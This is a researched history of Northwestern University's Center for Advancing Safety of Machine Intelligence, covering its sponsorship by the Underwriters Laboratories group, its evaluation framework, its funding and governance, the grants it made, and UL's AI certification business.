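# The Founding of Northwestern's Center for Advancing Safety of Machine Intelligence and Its Partnership with UL Research Institutes

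## Underwriters Laboratories and its first work with Northwestern, to 2021

The Center for Advancing Safety of Machine Intelligence (CASMI) is a research hub at Northwestern University's McCormick School of Engineering. It studies how machine learning, software that finds patterns in data and uses them to make predictions, affects human health and safety. Underwriters Laboratories, a nonprofit best known for product safety, sponsors the center. It promised $7 million over three years when the partners announced CASMI in February 2022, according to Northwestern Engineering's *Northwestern Launches Research Hub for AI Safety, Equity* (2022).

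Underwriters Laboratories began as a service to fire insurers. William Henry Merrill, a young electrical engineer, had inspected wiring for Boston's fire underwriters, who rejected his proposal that they open a testing laboratory. In 1893 he moved to Chicago, where he inspected the electrical installations at the World's Fair. Electricity was spreading through homes and businesses, and insurers bore much of the cost of the fires it caused. Two insurers' associations gave Merrill his first funding. He opened a small laboratory on the third floor of a fire insurance patrol station, with $350 worth of equipment, and signed his first test report on 24 March 1894. Most of the early work concerned extinguishers, fire doors and electrical wire.

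The routine that grew out of this laboratory starts with a safety standard, a document that sets out what a type of product must or must not do to count as safe. Underwriters Laboratories published its first in 1903, for tin-clad fire doors. A laboratory then tests samples of a product against the standard. If they pass, the certifier lets the manufacturer put a mark on the product, and for many products inspectors keep checking that what leaves the factory matches what the laboratory tested. Shoppers and building inspectors can therefore rely on a test they could not have run themselves. The mark, the letters UL in a circle, now appears on billions of products, according to UL Solutions' *Prospectus Supplement* (2025).

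All of this assumes that someone can define "safe" for the product in advance, in terms a laboratory can check. That is feasible for a fire door but harder for machine learning, because the same model can be harmless in one use and damaging in another.

### Three bodies and their names

For more than a century, Underwriters Laboratories was a single organisation that wrote standards, tested products and granted certification marks. On 1 January 2012 it moved testing and certification into a new for-profit subsidiary, UL LLC. On 27 June 2022, four months after the CASMI announcement, the group gave its three organisations new public names. The marks on products did not change, according to UL Research Institutes' *UL Enterprise Launches New Brands* (2022).

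| Name since June 2022 | Older or legal name | What it does | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UL Research Institutes | Underwriters Laboratories Inc. (still the legal name) | Research on risks to public safety | Its own board of trustees |
| UL Standards & Engagement | ULSE Inc. (legal name); standards came out under the Underwriters Laboratories name before 2022 | Writes safety standards and campaigns for safety | UL Research Institutes |
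| UL Solutions | UL LLC from 2012, UL Inc. by early 2022 | Sells testing, inspection and certification | UL Standards & Engagement |

UL Research Institutes controls UL Standards & Engagement as its only member, since a nonprofit of this type has members instead of shareholders. Underwriters Laboratories' *Reports on Federal Awards in Accordance with the Uniform Guidance*, its audited accounts for 2025, describe UL Research Institutes as a public charity and UL Standards & Engagement as a social welfare organisation, a tax status that allows more lobbying.

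UL Solutions listed on the New York Stock Exchange in April 2024 but raised no money for itself, because the shares sold belonged to UL Standards & Engagement. That organization sold 38.87 million shares at $28 each and sold more in September 2024 and December 2025, for net proceeds of about $3.2 billion over the two years. It kept control of the company. Based on the share counts in UL Solutions' *Proxy Statement* of April 2026, it held about 62% of the stock and, because its shares carry ten votes each and ordinary shares carry one, about 94% of the votes. It also chose four of the 12 nominees for the company's board that year. The charity that sponsors CASMI is therefore at the top of a chain of organizations that ends in a business selling certification, including, since 2025, certification of AI safety.

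### First steps in AI

In May 2019 Underwriters Laboratories joined the Partnership on AI, a membership body in which technology companies, academics and civil rights organisations study AI's effects on society. Members take part in working groups, and Underwriters Laboratories (2019) said it was particularly interested in the one on safety-critical AI, which covers areas such as healthcare and transportation. Its idea of safety already included fairness, which is not usually a fire laboratory's concern. David Wroth, its director of data science, said that AI systems need to "enhance safety, provide fair judgments, and respect privacy and security".

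By then Underwriters Laboratories was also drafting its own standard, UL 4600, which came out on 1 April 2020. It covers autonomous products that work without human supervision, especially self-driving cars. According to UL's *Intent and key principles*, the scope of UL 4600 includes the reliability of the hardware and software that machine learning needs. Philip Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle safety specialist at the company Edge Case Research, led the standard's development with Underwriters Laboratories. An outside panel that included vehicle makers, insurers, regulators, university researchers and a consumer group proposed, reviewed and voted on the text.

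UL 4600 requires the developer to produce a safety case, which UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) defines as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular application in a specified environment. The argument must cover matters such as risk analysis, testing and data integrity, but the developer can choose the technology. "We're not standardizing the product," Koopman said in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*.

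Underwriters Laboratories (2020) stated at publication that UL 4600 sets no pass mark or acceptable level of risk, and has no requirements for the ethics of a product's behaviour or of the decision to release it. The organisation could therefore examine an autonomous system without defining a good result in advance, but it had left open who should judge the result and by what measure. Its work with Northwestern took up a similar question less than five months after the standard was published. The link is an inference from the dates and the subject, since UL 4600 does not appear in the announcement of that work.

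### The Machine Learning Impact Initiative

On 24 August 2020 the two organisations announced the Machine Learning Impact Initiative, a research collaboration meant to produce a method for assessing how applications of machine learning affect human health and safety. (The announcement on the sponsor's website now carries the name UL Research Institutes, which the organisation did not adopt until 2022.) UL Research Institutes' *Exploring the Impacts of Machine Learning With Northwestern University* (2020) set four questions:

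- Where should research focus, to understand the hazards of machine learning better?
- How can researchers better understand the risks inherent in the technology itself?
- How do particular disciplines and areas of life apply it?
- Where might the greatest effects on individual health and on the safety of society fall?

These questions concern the state of the field, not the safety of a given product, and the near-term goals were correspondingly modest. The partners planned to build a network of researchers first, then a roadmap of the areas that most needed work. Over the long term, they meant to establish a research hub that would draw in professionals from all the relevant disciplines. That hub became CASMI, so the partners had the idea of a permanent centre eighteen months before anyone announced one. The 2020 announcement gave no budget.

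Terry Brady, the chief executive of Underwriters Laboratories, said the aim was "to establish a community of inquiry". Kristian Hammond, a professor of computer science who later became CASMI's executive director, led the work at Northwestern.

### The evaluation framework

The initiative's first substantial product was a method, which Hammond, Jenkins and colleagues described in a January 2021 technical report, *A Framework for the Design and Evaluation of Machine Learning Applications*. *Separating facts and evaluation* (Jenkins, Hammond and colleagues, 2022), published in the journal *AI & Society*, gave a fuller account of the reasoning and reported the results of a first trial. Its lead author, Ryan Jenkins, is a philosopher, and his three co-authors are computer scientists. Underwriters Laboratories and a National Science Foundation grant on predictive policing funded the work.

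Jenkins and colleagues argued that AI ethics had split into two kinds of writing, neither of much use to an engineer. Governments, companies and professional bodies had issued dozens of codes built on words such as fairness and transparency, which apply everywhere but give little guidance. For example, an opaque model may be unobjectionable when it recommends advertisements but unacceptable when it decides on bank loans. A large literature also examined single systems in detail, but its lessons did not carry over to other fields. Jenkins and colleagues proposed a "middle-out" approach, which works at the level in between, that of domains such as journalism, medicine and law.

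The framework has two phases. Phase one establishes the facts about a system, under three heads.

The first category is data. An evaluator asks where the data came from, how the developers gathered, cleaned and combined them, and which people or cases are missing. A system for approving passport photos that was trained only on white faces will work badly for everyone else, and the evaluator can spot this problem by examining the training set.

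The evaluator next describes the algorithm, including which features the developers selected, how they trained, tested and retrained the model, how accurate it is, and how transparent its workings are. The third category is interaction with users. The evaluator records what the system does (recommend, diagnose, predict), who uses it, and whether those users have the skill to question it. The evaluator does not make judgements at this stage. If a machine hands control to a person whenever it cannot decide, the evaluator records this and considers only later whether it is a problem. The handover may be fine in a credit assessment but dangerous in a moving car.

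In phase two, evaluators judge the system by the goals and values of the domain that uses it. Jenkins and colleagues define a domain as a group of people who knowingly share an enterprise and roughly agree on its purpose. A goal is "an outcome we hope to accomplish in a domain", and they mean this as an aspiration, since many people in any field work mainly for money or reputation. A value is a quality of the activity that members want to preserve while pursuing the goal. For example, a teacher may have the goal of interesting her students in a subject and value honesty, which rules out lying to interest them. Evaluators find goals and values by asking practitioners why they chose the field and what they give each other awards for, and by reading professional codes of ethics. They then use the facts from phase one to judge whether the system serves the goals and respects the values.

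#### A worked case: predicting reoffending

The paper's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that uses more than 100 factors to estimate the risk that a convicted person will offend again. Jenkins and colleagues treat it as an aid to parole boards. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS tended to overestimate the risk for black people and underestimate it for white people.

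They go almost straight to phase two, so the phase-one questions here are examples based on their general list. On data, an evaluator would ask where the 100-odd factors come from, and whether the model learned to predict new crimes or only new arrests, which also depend on whom the police choose to watch. On the algorithm, the evaluator would ask how often it errs, in which direction and for whom. On interaction, the evaluator would ask whether board members, who see a risk estimate before they decide, also see the reasons behind it.

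The first objection in phase two is that COMPAS is unfair. If ProPublica was right, which other researchers dispute, the tool violates a central value of criminal justice. Jenkins and colleagues then remove that objection by supposing that COMPAS predicted perfectly. They expect that most people would still be uneasy. They explain that parole is meant to rehabilitate prisoners and return them to society under supervision, but a risk score leads the board to think instead about whether the person will commit a crime. Better accuracy would not fix this, because the problem is that the tool doesn't suit the institution.

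This is the paper's most interesting argument, but it is fragile. Two careful evaluators could agree on every fact about COMPAS and reach opposite verdicts, because the argument depends on the purpose of parole and on the choice of domain. The list of goals for law from the authors' own workshop includes deterring crime and maintaining order, which a good forecast might well serve. A *Washington Post* article in the paper's bibliography describes COMPAS as a program for bail and sentencing decisions, and the risk of a new offence is much more relevant in a bail hearing.

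Their case about recommendation algorithms is easier to accept. An algorithm that shows people what they like is suitable for advertising. When the same algorithm selects the news people see, it works against journalism, which exists partly to tell people things they need to know but may not want to hear. Even here, a reviewer asked why Facebook should count as journalism at all. Jenkins and colleagues replied that about 31% of Americans regularly got news there, but admitted that the boundaries of domains need more thought.

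#### What the separation gains, and whether it holds

Jenkins and colleagues expect several benefits from keeping the phases separate. Evaluators can settle the facts by agreed methods before they turn to the contested questions. When a dispute arises, everyone can see whether it is about the system or the standard used to judge it. The phases also require different expertise, since an engineer can trace a data set without a theory of justice, and a judge or doctor can explain their profession's purpose without reading code.

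The obvious objection is that choosing which facts to collect already involves values. An evaluator of COMPAS who records how often the tool wrongly rates people of each race as high-risk may find a bias, while one who records whether a given score corresponds to the same rate of reoffending in each group may find none. *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (2022) argues more generally that the technical routines for evaluating models carry moral assumptions. For instance, evaluators ordinarily just compare a model's predictions with the right answers, which ignores how developers built it and how much energy it consumes. The framework does better on how the model was built, because it includes the origin of the data. But its list of facts also omits energy use, so an evaluator who follows it will have nothing to say about energy in phase two.

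Jenkins and colleagues anticipated this objection. They grant that the line between facts and values in technology is controversial and that design decisions are often value-laden. They claim only that describing a system and judging it are separate projects with separate methods. That claim withstands the objection, but a stronger one that CASMI has sometimes come close to making does not. CASMI's *Roadmap for Research on the Human Impact of Machine Learning Applications* (2022), for example, calls phase one "objective" and phase two "often a more subjective process".

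#### The first trial

The partners tried out the framework at an online workshop in November 2020 and again in June 2021. Fifty-two researchers and practitioners attended the first workshop, in groups of five to eight covering law, journalism, medicine, business, manufacturing and robotics. Each group worked through two or three cases.

One participant objected that "People have goals; domains do not have goals." Jenkins and colleagues replied that it is enough to find aims most reasonable practitioners could accept. Perhaps the most common concern was profit, which is why many companies adopt machine learning. Jenkins and colleagues would not count profit as a goal, because it does not distinguish one field from another, but they were willing to treat it as a constraint. They had no method for trading one value against another. The groups did not reach consensus on the goals and values of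 their fields. Jenkins and colleagues claimed only a proof of concept, and the evidence for their framework is a short trial that they ran and reported themselves.

The roadmap promised in 2020 appeared in August 2022 and grew directly out of this exercise. When current methods could not answer one of the framework's questions, such as whether a data set represents a population, CASMI made it a research topic. It ended up with about 200 questions, one group of which concerns access to the systems being evaluated. Private companies build most of the systems that affect individuals and do not disclose how they work, so an outside evaluator may be unable to complete even phase one.

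## The February 2022 announcement: terms, money and motives

On 7 February 2022, eight days before it announced CASMI, Underwriters Laboratories (2022) committed $1.8 billion to safety science. It said the money came from special dividends (one-off payments to a company's owner) from its for-profit subsidiary UL Inc., now UL Solutions. The commitment would benefit two nonprofits, the existing research organisation and the new UL Standards & Engagement.

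Most of the research Underwriters Laboratories described was in areas such as fire, batteries and people's exposure to environmental hazards. It named autonomous systems and artificial intelligence as examples of emerging risks it would now have more resources to study. It also planned to hire more researchers and add facilities. It did not say how much money would go to AI, how it would divide the total between the two nonprofits, or how quickly they would spend it.

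### What the filings and accounts confirm

The nonprofit's tax filing for 2021 supports part of this account, in that a very large sum arrived shortly before the announcement. ProPublica's *Underwriters Laboratories Inc*, which compiles figures from the organisation's filings, shows revenue of $1.22 billion for the year, up from $34 million in 2020. But exactly $1.2 billion of it appears under "sales of assets", and only $1.9 million under investment income, where nonprofits normally report dividends. The $1.2 billion may still be the dividend, since US tax law treats some payouts from a company to its owner as proceeds of a sale, but the published figures don't show whether it is.

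That leaves $600 million. UL Solutions wrote in its sustainability report for 2022 that it paid the $1.8 billion to UL Standards & Engagement over 2021 and 2022. The research organisation reported revenue of $1.6 million in 2022, so the second payment probably stayed with the standards organisation. UL Solutions may have borrowed to make that payment. In January 2022 it arranged new loans and initially drew $700 million, although it owed nothing on its earlier credit lines.

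The 2021 filing also lists expenses of $7.69 billion. This cannot be ordinary spending, because the whole group, including UL Inc., spent about $2.3 billion that year. The nonprofit most likely gave its shares in the company to the new standards organisation and recorded their value as an expense. Underwriters Laboratories reported in its audited 2021 accounts that the new organisation had taken over the standards work on 30 November 2021 and owned all of the company.

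Those accounts cover the whole group, so payments between its members cancel out and the dividends do not appear. They do show that the group then put $1.64 billion into investment portfolios in March 2022 to support its nonprofit mission over the long term. The $1.8 billion was therefore closer to an endowment than to a research budget, and its value could fall. Underwriters Laboratories recorded $162 million of investment losses for 2022.

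### The terms of 15 February

Underwriters Laboratories (2022) and Northwestern announced CASMI on 15 February in nearly identical statements. The Digital Safety Research Institute (DSRI), a new institute within Underwriters Laboratories, would commit $7 million over three years and provide "expertise and resources", which the partners did not itemise.

Northwestern would host the center, but the two institutions would lead its research and operations together, so UL Research Institutes would help run the work as well as pay for it. The partners did not explain how they would divide decisions or settle disagreements.

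Kristian Hammond became CASMI's executive director. His counterpart, Christopher Cramer, was both chief research officer of Underwriters Laboratories and acting executive director of DSRI.

The institute was so new that its name was still changing. The Daily Northwestern's *Northwestern creates new research hub focused on artificial intelligence* (2022) called it the Digital Intelligence Safety Research Institute, and Northwestern Engineering used both DSRI and the older abbreviation, DISRI, in the same announcement. The institute had no permanent head until September, when UL Research Institutes (2022) appointed Jill Crisman, who had been principal director for AI and machine learning in the US defense department's research and engineering office. The institute's task was to understand and reduce the risks of big data, machine learning, AI and autonomous systems.

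UL Research Institutes came closest to linking the dividends to CASMI when it described Crisman's appointment as part of the $1.8 billion commitment. The new money paid for an expansion that included DSRI, which in turn paid for CASMI. Neither partner said outright that the $7 million came from the dividends.

CASMI would follow what the partners called a "distributed research" model. It would connect teams from several institutions and disciplines, rather than gather researchers at Northwestern, and share their ideas and results widely. By the end of the first year, the partners aimed to have funded the first projects and begun sharing the results. That schedule was ambitious, since a team would have to win a grant, do the work and have something to report within twelve months. For the second and third years, the partners promised more research but committed only to "exploring opportunities"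 to connect companies with the network.

#### How large the commitment was

Spread evenly, $7 million over three years comes to about $2.3 million a year. The full amount is 0.4% of the $1.8 billion, but this comparison makes CASMI look smaller than it was, because it sets three years of spending against a fund that was meant to last. Annual spending is a better yardstick:

| Year | Spending by the nonprofit | $2.3 million as a share |
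|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $15 million (research programme only) | about 16% |
| 2022 | $59.2 million (all expenses) | about 4% |
| 2023 | $91.7 million (all expenses) | about 2.5% |

The first row comes from the audited accounts of Underwriters Laboratories and the other two from tax data compiled by ProPublica. The 2021 figure leaves out administration and public education, so the rows are not strictly comparable. Even so, the promised sum was large relative to the sponsor's research spending when it was planning CASMI. It became a minor item within two years because the rest of the organisation grew.

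#### What the partners left out

The announcements do not specify who would own software, data sets or inventions from the research, or whether the sponsor could review papers before publication. They also omit the payment schedule and what would happen when the three years ended.

The announcement's most important omission is the terms for publication. A promise to share results widely is weaker than a contractual right to publish them, because a sponsor could share most of the work it funded and still delay or block a paper that embarrassed it. There is no sign that Underwriters Laboratories sought this power, but the announced terms do not rule it out.

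### Why a product-safety body paid for this

The leaders of Underwriters Laboratories explained the decision mainly in terms of the organisation's mission. Terrence Brady, its chief executive, said on 7 February that technology was changing faster and that "safety threats are outpacing even that rapid change". Eight days later he said that the organisation's long history of safety science made it "exceptionally well positioned" to support research on machine learning. In *129 Years*, an anniversary essay, he traced this mission back to Merrill's work on electricity, a view that makes AI the latest risky new technology.

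Cramer wanted "approaches and tests" that would build equity into machine learning, and to hold the technology to "standards guided by both safety and ethical considerations". In *A Message From Chris Cramer*, he also tied the $1.8 billion to the pace of technological change. Hammond, speaking for Northwestern, said the goal was to "go beyond platitudes" and work out what safety means for these systems when people use them.

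These statements explain Underwriters Laboratories' interest in AI more fully than its decision to pay a university, or to do so in February 2022. The group's structure and finances suggest some further reasons, though its leaders did not give them.

One explanation for the grant is that the research organisation suddenly had far more money than it was used to spending. It spent $15 million on its research programme in 2021 and ended the year with net assets of about $1.08 billion. Expanding its own research would take time because it would have to hire people and equip laboratories. Funding a university that already has both is quicker.

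DSRI also had little work of its own to build on. In its 2021 accounts, Underwriters Laboratories listed its research areas as fire, batteries, chemicals, health and international safety, and did not mention AI. Northwestern could offer computer scientists, a network of outside researchers and the evaluation framework, so the new institute could announce a substantial programme in the month it was founded, before it had a permanent director.

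The group may also have had a longer-term commercial motive. UL Research Institutes says that its discoveries support the standards and policies that UL Standards & Engagement develops. UL Solutions then sells testing and certification, often against those standards. Research on evaluating machine learning could eventually contribute to both. Cramer's references to "tests" and "standards" are consistent with this motive, but he did not mention certification, and both words have ordinary scientific meanings.

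The new money and the lack of in-house researchers explain the timing fairly well. The route to certification is harder to judge from the partners' 2022 statements, and what the rest of the UL group did later is better evidence.

### The commercial interest in AI safety

A group that sells certification stands to gain if customers and governments accept that AI products need certifying, especially if they accept its definition of a safe product. The nonprofits share in that gain through UL Standards & Engagement's stake in UL Solutions. UL Standards & Engagement sold shares for $78 each in December 2025, according to Latham & Watkins (2025), the law firm that advised UL Solutions on the sale. The shares were priced at $28 when the company went public.

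On 3 November 2025, UL Solutions launched an AI certification service based on UL 3115, a document it had published three days earlier (UL Solutions, 2025). UL 3115 is an outline of investigation, a set of safety criteria that UL Solutions writes for a technology that has no established UL standard. A product that meets the criteria may carry the UL Mark. The company therefore sets the safety criteria, checks whether products meet them and charges for the work.

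UL Solutions also sells advice on responsible AI development and a service that verifies marketing claims about AI. Advice and certification can conflict, because a certifier may be reluctant to fail a product it helped to design. The company says it cannot consult for customers whose medical devices it assesses under certain European, British and international schemes. It announced no similar limit for AI.

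#### What the certificate covers

UL 3115 applies to products as different as circuit breakers, heating controls and customer-service chatbots. UL Solutions' *UL 3115 AI Safety Certification Services for AI-Enabled Products* groups the criteria under three headings:

- **Technical:** robustness, reliability, and the management of risk and quality.
- **Ethical:** fairness, bias and data privacy.
- **Governance:** data collection, documentation, and how the developer manages the product over its life.

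Assessors also consider whether people can understand and override the system. The criteria are meant to supplement the safety standards for particular types of product, so a circuit breaker that uses AI would still have to meet the usual rules for circuit breakers.

UL Solutions (2026) announced the first two certifications on 12 March 2026. One went to Qcells for an AI agent that helps manage energy in data centers, and the other to Omniconn for software that runs building systems. The company said that "comprehensive assessments" had confirmed the systems' robustness and reliability. Jennifer Scanlon, its chief executive, said that "independent safety certification is essential to public trust", a claim that also promotes the certification her company sells.

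Two months later Robert Slone, the company's chief scientist, described a more limited process in UL Solutions' *Building Trust in AI* (2026). He said that the company delivered the service entirely through document review and that "physical testing is not taking place". Customers submit documents that show how they built their systems. Later in the interview he said "we test how a system responds under different conditions", which is hard to reconcile with a review of documents alone. He may have been describing the approach in general, or the tests that customers run and report.

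According to Slone, a certificate applies to one version of a product in a particular use at a particular time, and does not mean that AI is safe in general. The service also differs from the laboratory testing that made the UL Mark familiar, but a buyer who sees the mark on an AI product could easily assume that the product went through the same kind of testing.

#### From certification to standards

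UL Standards & Engagement moved more slowly. It adopted or updated 278 standards in 2025, but its *2025 Annual Report* (2026) highlights none on AI safety. The report mentions AI as a possible aid to drafting standards and as a topic at workshops in China held with UL Solutions. The organisation's main earlier standard in this area, UL 4600 for autonomous products, remained active. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission's calendar notice *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists an April 2026 meeting of the UL 4600 committee to discuss proposals and comments.

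UL 3115 then began to enter the standards process. CPSC's *UL 3115* (2026) lists a technical committee's kickoff meeting on 9 June 2026, which commission staff planned to attend at the request of UL Standards & Engagement. The notice already calls UL 3115 a "Standard for Safety". Under UL Standards & Engagement's *ULSE ANSI Accredited Procedures* (2025), however, a technical committee must develop a full ANSI/UL standard and establish it by consensus, so the company's approval alone is not enough. Anyone may appeal in writing against the committee's decisions.

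For AI, the company wrote the criteria and certified products before the standards committee started, although the group's own descriptions suggest that research comes first, then a standard, then certification. This strengthens the concern about commercial influence, because the committee began with a text written by a business already selling certificates based on it. Committee members can change that text, but a first draft usually shapes the discussion.

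None of this shows that CASMI's research served the certification business. UL Solutions says that UL 3115 aligns with guidance from international standards bodies and refers to European regulation, and its description of the service does not mention CASMI or DSRI. UL 3115 also applies one set of criteria across many kinds of product, while the partners' framework evaluates each system against the goals and values of its field. Both cover fairness and transparency, but these topics appear in most documents on AI ethics.

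#### Separate bodies and open results

The group's main protection against this conflict of interest is its legal structure. The charity that funds CASMI has its own trustees and sells no certification. UL Solutions has a separate board, which in 2022 judged all ten of its non-executive directors independent of the company.

The separated organisations still shared leaders. In June 2022 James Shannon chaired the boards of both UL Research Institutes and UL Solutions. Brady was chief executive of the research charity and chaired the board of the standards organisation. According to ProPublica, Brady received $1.6 million from the charity in 2022 and $2.8 million from related organisations. The data do not show which organisation paid the larger sum or what it was for, and some of it may have been for earlier work. But Brady did have a financial connection to the wider group when CASMI began.

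The promise to share results answers the objection better. If CASMI publishes a method for detecting bias, a rival certifier can use it as freely as UL Solutions, and outside researchers can test whether it works. The group would still benefit if the research increased demand for certification in general, but it would have to compete for the business.

Even if every result is published, a sponsor can influence a field by funding research that leads to tests and certificates and passing over research that might lead to a ban or a decision not to use AI at all. Joint leadership gave Underwriters Laboratories a say in choosing the center's research topics.

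## How the partnership was governed and what it paid for, April 2022 to December 2026

CASMI opened on 8 April 2022 with a ribbon-cutting in Northwestern's Mudd Hall and an online panel on AI ethics that drew 145 guests. The speeches touched on how the two partners would run the center together, which the February announcement had left vague. Cramer said that "our approach is not typical for industry working in universities", according to Northwestern Engineering's *CASMI Celebrates Launch with Ribbon Cutting, Panel Discussion*. He said the governance and leadership would let CASMI recruit the best ideas from around the world.

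Cramer also mentioned an advisory board that included people from industry and developers of commercial products. Hammond said the leaders of the first five outside projects had joined CASMI's Governance Advisory Committee. Neither said whether these were the same body, or who chose the projects.

### Who advised and who decided

CASMI described how it chose grants more fully in August 2022, when it invited proposals for a second round. According to its *Call for Proposals*, staff first checked that each proposal was eligible and complete. An advisory review panel then recommended which ones to fund, based mainly on intellectual merit, the urgency of the problem, wider effects, fit with CASMI's mission and the chances of a useful result.

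An Executive Committee made the final choice. Every grantee sent it a progress report each quarter, and any project longer than a year had to show enough progress in its first year to keep its funding.

The Governance Advisory Committee, to which each participating institution nominated one member, advised on CASMI's direction, collaborations and future programs. The call gives it no part in selecting projects. Control of the money therefore lay with the Executive Committee, but the call does not list that committee's members or how many each partner appointed. UL Research Institutes probably had seats, since it led the center jointly with Northwestern.

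Cramer's advisory board was most likely the Governance Advisory Committee. The call describes no other standing advisory body, and photographs published with the launch story show two of the outside project leaders at a committee meeting. But all five project leaders were academics, so the committee would have needed other members to match Cramer's description, and the partners did not identify any. A separate industry board is possible, but the partners' statements contain no other evidence of one.

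### Grantees as advisers

Researchers are useful on a committee like this because they know which problems are unsolved and which methods have already failed. As academics with reputations of their own, they could also object if the research agenda shifted towards the UL group's commercial interests. The call promised project leaders "full autonomy" in carrying out their research, which gave them some protection if they objected.

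However, these advisers depended on the program they advised. A grantee who hopes for another award has a reason not to tell the funder about problems, and may recommend future topics that resemble their own work. Funders usually manage this conflict by asking people to step aside from decisions that affect them. The call contains no such rule for the committee or the review panel, and it does not list the panel's members.

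The second round of grants offers mild reassurance that committee members did not win more money for themselves. None of the five outside researchers who joined the committee in spring 2022 led any of the eight projects that CASMI chose that November. Only one of their universities, Wisconsin–Madison, won again, with a different researcher and subject.

There is more reason to think they influenced the agenda. At least two of the evaluation framework paper's four authors led CASMI projects. Ryan Jenkins of California Polytechnic State University (Cal Poly), the lead author, led one of the first outside projects, on ways to measure a system's impact, and therefore also sat on the committee. Hammond, his co-author, directed CASMI and led a project that refined the framework for predictive policing.

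The August call was then for work that fitted CASMI's research roadmap, which had grown out of the framework. The call's priorities fell under data, algorithms, interaction and evaluation. A researcher who thought the framework was misconceived had little reason to apply, though it is normal for a center to fund work on its founding idea.

Northwestern had a more obvious conflict of interest because it helped run the selection and its own faculty led three of the eight winning projects. Those faculty members entered the same open call as everyone else. Northwestern did not say in its announcement of the awards how many proposals came in or from where, so outsiders cannot tell whether three out of eight was a high share.

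### What the grants paid for

The first projects began in spring 2022 at six universities. *CASMI 2023 Call for Proposals* (CASMI Northwestern, 2022) lists the five outside Northwestern: New York University, MIT, UC Santa Cruz, the University of Wisconsin and Cal Poly. CASMI's news archive shows no call for proposals before August 2022, so the partners probably approached these teams directly.

CASMI's *Projects* lists sixteen projects without dates. Eight belong to the second round, and most or all of the others probably date from the first. Those other eight include a system at MIT for tracing where data come from, a project at Santa Cruz on whether explanations of an AI system's behavior are robust, and one at Northwestern on formal specifications for assistive robots.

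The partners began sharing results within a year, as they had hoped. In October 2022, CASMI researchers presented a method for generating stress tests for safety-critical systems such as self-driving cars. A month later, others reported that crowd-sourced and geographic data covered rural and urban areas unequally, which matters for any road-safety tool that relies on such data. A "Human Impact Scorecard" for assessing how an AI system affects people's well-being followed in January 2023.

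#### The open call

CASMI circulated the call on 22 August 2022 and closed it on 26 September. It offered up to $275,000 per project for work that would start in January 2023 and end by December 2024. CASMI wanted results people could use, such as data sets, tools, guidelines or benchmarks. It was less likely to fund theoretical work on ethics, or projects to build a particular machine-learning system.

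The call also clarified the promise to share results by stating that CASMI intended all grantees to make their work public "to the extent possible", but it does not specify who would decide what was possible. Outside teams worked under subcontracts that followed the master agreement between UL Research Institutes and Northwestern, and any firm right to publish would have to be in those documents.

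The winners shared $2.2 million, according to Northwestern Engineering's *Funding New Research to Operationalize Safety in Artificial Intelligence* (2023). That is eight times the maximum award, so either every team received the full amount or the total is an upper limit. The eight projects involved seven institutions, and only the University of Amsterdam was outside the United States. Natali Helberger of Amsterdam was co-investigator on a project led from Northwestern.

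#### Three of the projects

Kenneth Holstein of Carnegie Mellon University asked how social workers can make good decisions with help from a predictive model. These models learn from labels, such as whether someone judged a past behavior to be harmful, that only approximate what the social worker wants to know. A model can therefore predict its labels accurately and still lead to bad decisions. Holstein's team planned to study how experienced staff work with these predictions and to develop methods that support their judgment.

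At Northeastern University, David Choffnes and Christo Wilson studied dark patterns, interface designs that interfere with people's decisions. They wanted to know whether AI makes existing dark patterns worse and whether it creates new ones. They planned to examine consumer electronics and other software, measure how common dark patterns are, and ask users what they notice. Of the eight projects, this was the closest to the traditional business of Underwriters Laboratories because it concerned products in people's homes, although the harm was to users' autonomy rather than their bodies.

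Sharon Yixuan Li of Wisconsin–Madison studied whether systems adapted from a large existing model, such as OpenAI's GPT-3, inherit that model's unfairness and its trouble with inputs unlike its training data. In July 2023 CASMI reported that its researchers had found a simple way to spot such inputs to language models.

In these projects, "safety" meant protecting people from harms such as unfair treatment and manipulation by systems already in use or close to it, not preventing a catastrophe caused by much more capable AI. In June 2023, Hammond publicly called the idea that AI could wipe out humanity "shockingly overly dramatic" and a distraction, according to CASMI. The narrower definition suited a sponsor with a background in product testing because researchers can observe and measure the harms it covers.

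#### Workshops and a federal framework

CASMI also held workshops. The most consequential was probably one in Washington in October 2023, which it designed and led with two partner organizations. The workshop aimed to help expand the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to better address the social setting in which people use AI. This gave CASMI a way to contribute to standards without going through the UL group.

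### What the tax filings show

American charities list their grants to other US organizations in Schedule I of their annual tax return. Two commercial databases, Cause IQ's *UL Research Institutes (UL)* and Kindora's *Underwriters Laboratories*, summarize what the charity reported giving to Northwestern:

| Fiscal year | Grants to Northwestern | Database |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $967,500 | Cause IQ |
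| 2023 | $2,316,716 | Cause IQ |
| 2024 (probably) | $2,623,627 | Kindora |
| Total | $5,907,843 | |

The last date is an inference. Kindora labels that grant 2025, but it labels the two earlier grants a year later than Cause IQ, which ties each one to a fiscal year ending in December. Both databases give the same amounts for the earlier grants. However, Kindora wrongly lists its source as Form 990-PF, which private foundations file, while this charity files the ordinary Form 990. The figures are therefore good secondary evidence, but they can't replace Schedule I itself.

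These figures are also not CASMI's budget. The databases describe the grants only as "research", and the recipient is the whole university. UL Research Institutes may well have paid for other work there, since a November 2023 headline on CASMI's site said that UL was expanding its partnership with Northwestern and mentioned sustainability as well as safety. Northwestern also passed on the awards to outside teams, so its figure should include, for example, Carnegie Mellon's share. UL Research Institutes made direct grants to Purdue and MIT, which both had CASMI projects, but those grants were probably for something else.

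If all of the sponsor's cash for CASMI went through these grants, the center had received at most $5.9 million by the end of 2024, about $1.1 million less than the $7 million promised. The sponsor may still have kept its promise. The three years ran until February 2025, so a final payment could appear in the next return, and the charity may have recorded some costs under other headings.

In the most recent of these filings, Northwestern received about 30% of the charity's $8.6 million in grants, more than three times as much as Duke University, the second-largest recipient.

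### After the three-year term

On 14 November 2024 CASMI won a Chicago Innovation Award, after reaching the final hundred in each of the two previous years. There were 350 nominations and 22 winners. Twelve judges considered whether each entry filled an unmet need, created new value, was unique and had demonstrated impact, according to UL Research Institutes' *CASMI Wins 2024 Chicago Innovation Award* (2024). The award goes to products and services from the Chicago region, so it is better evidence of CASMI's local reputation than of its effect on AI safety.

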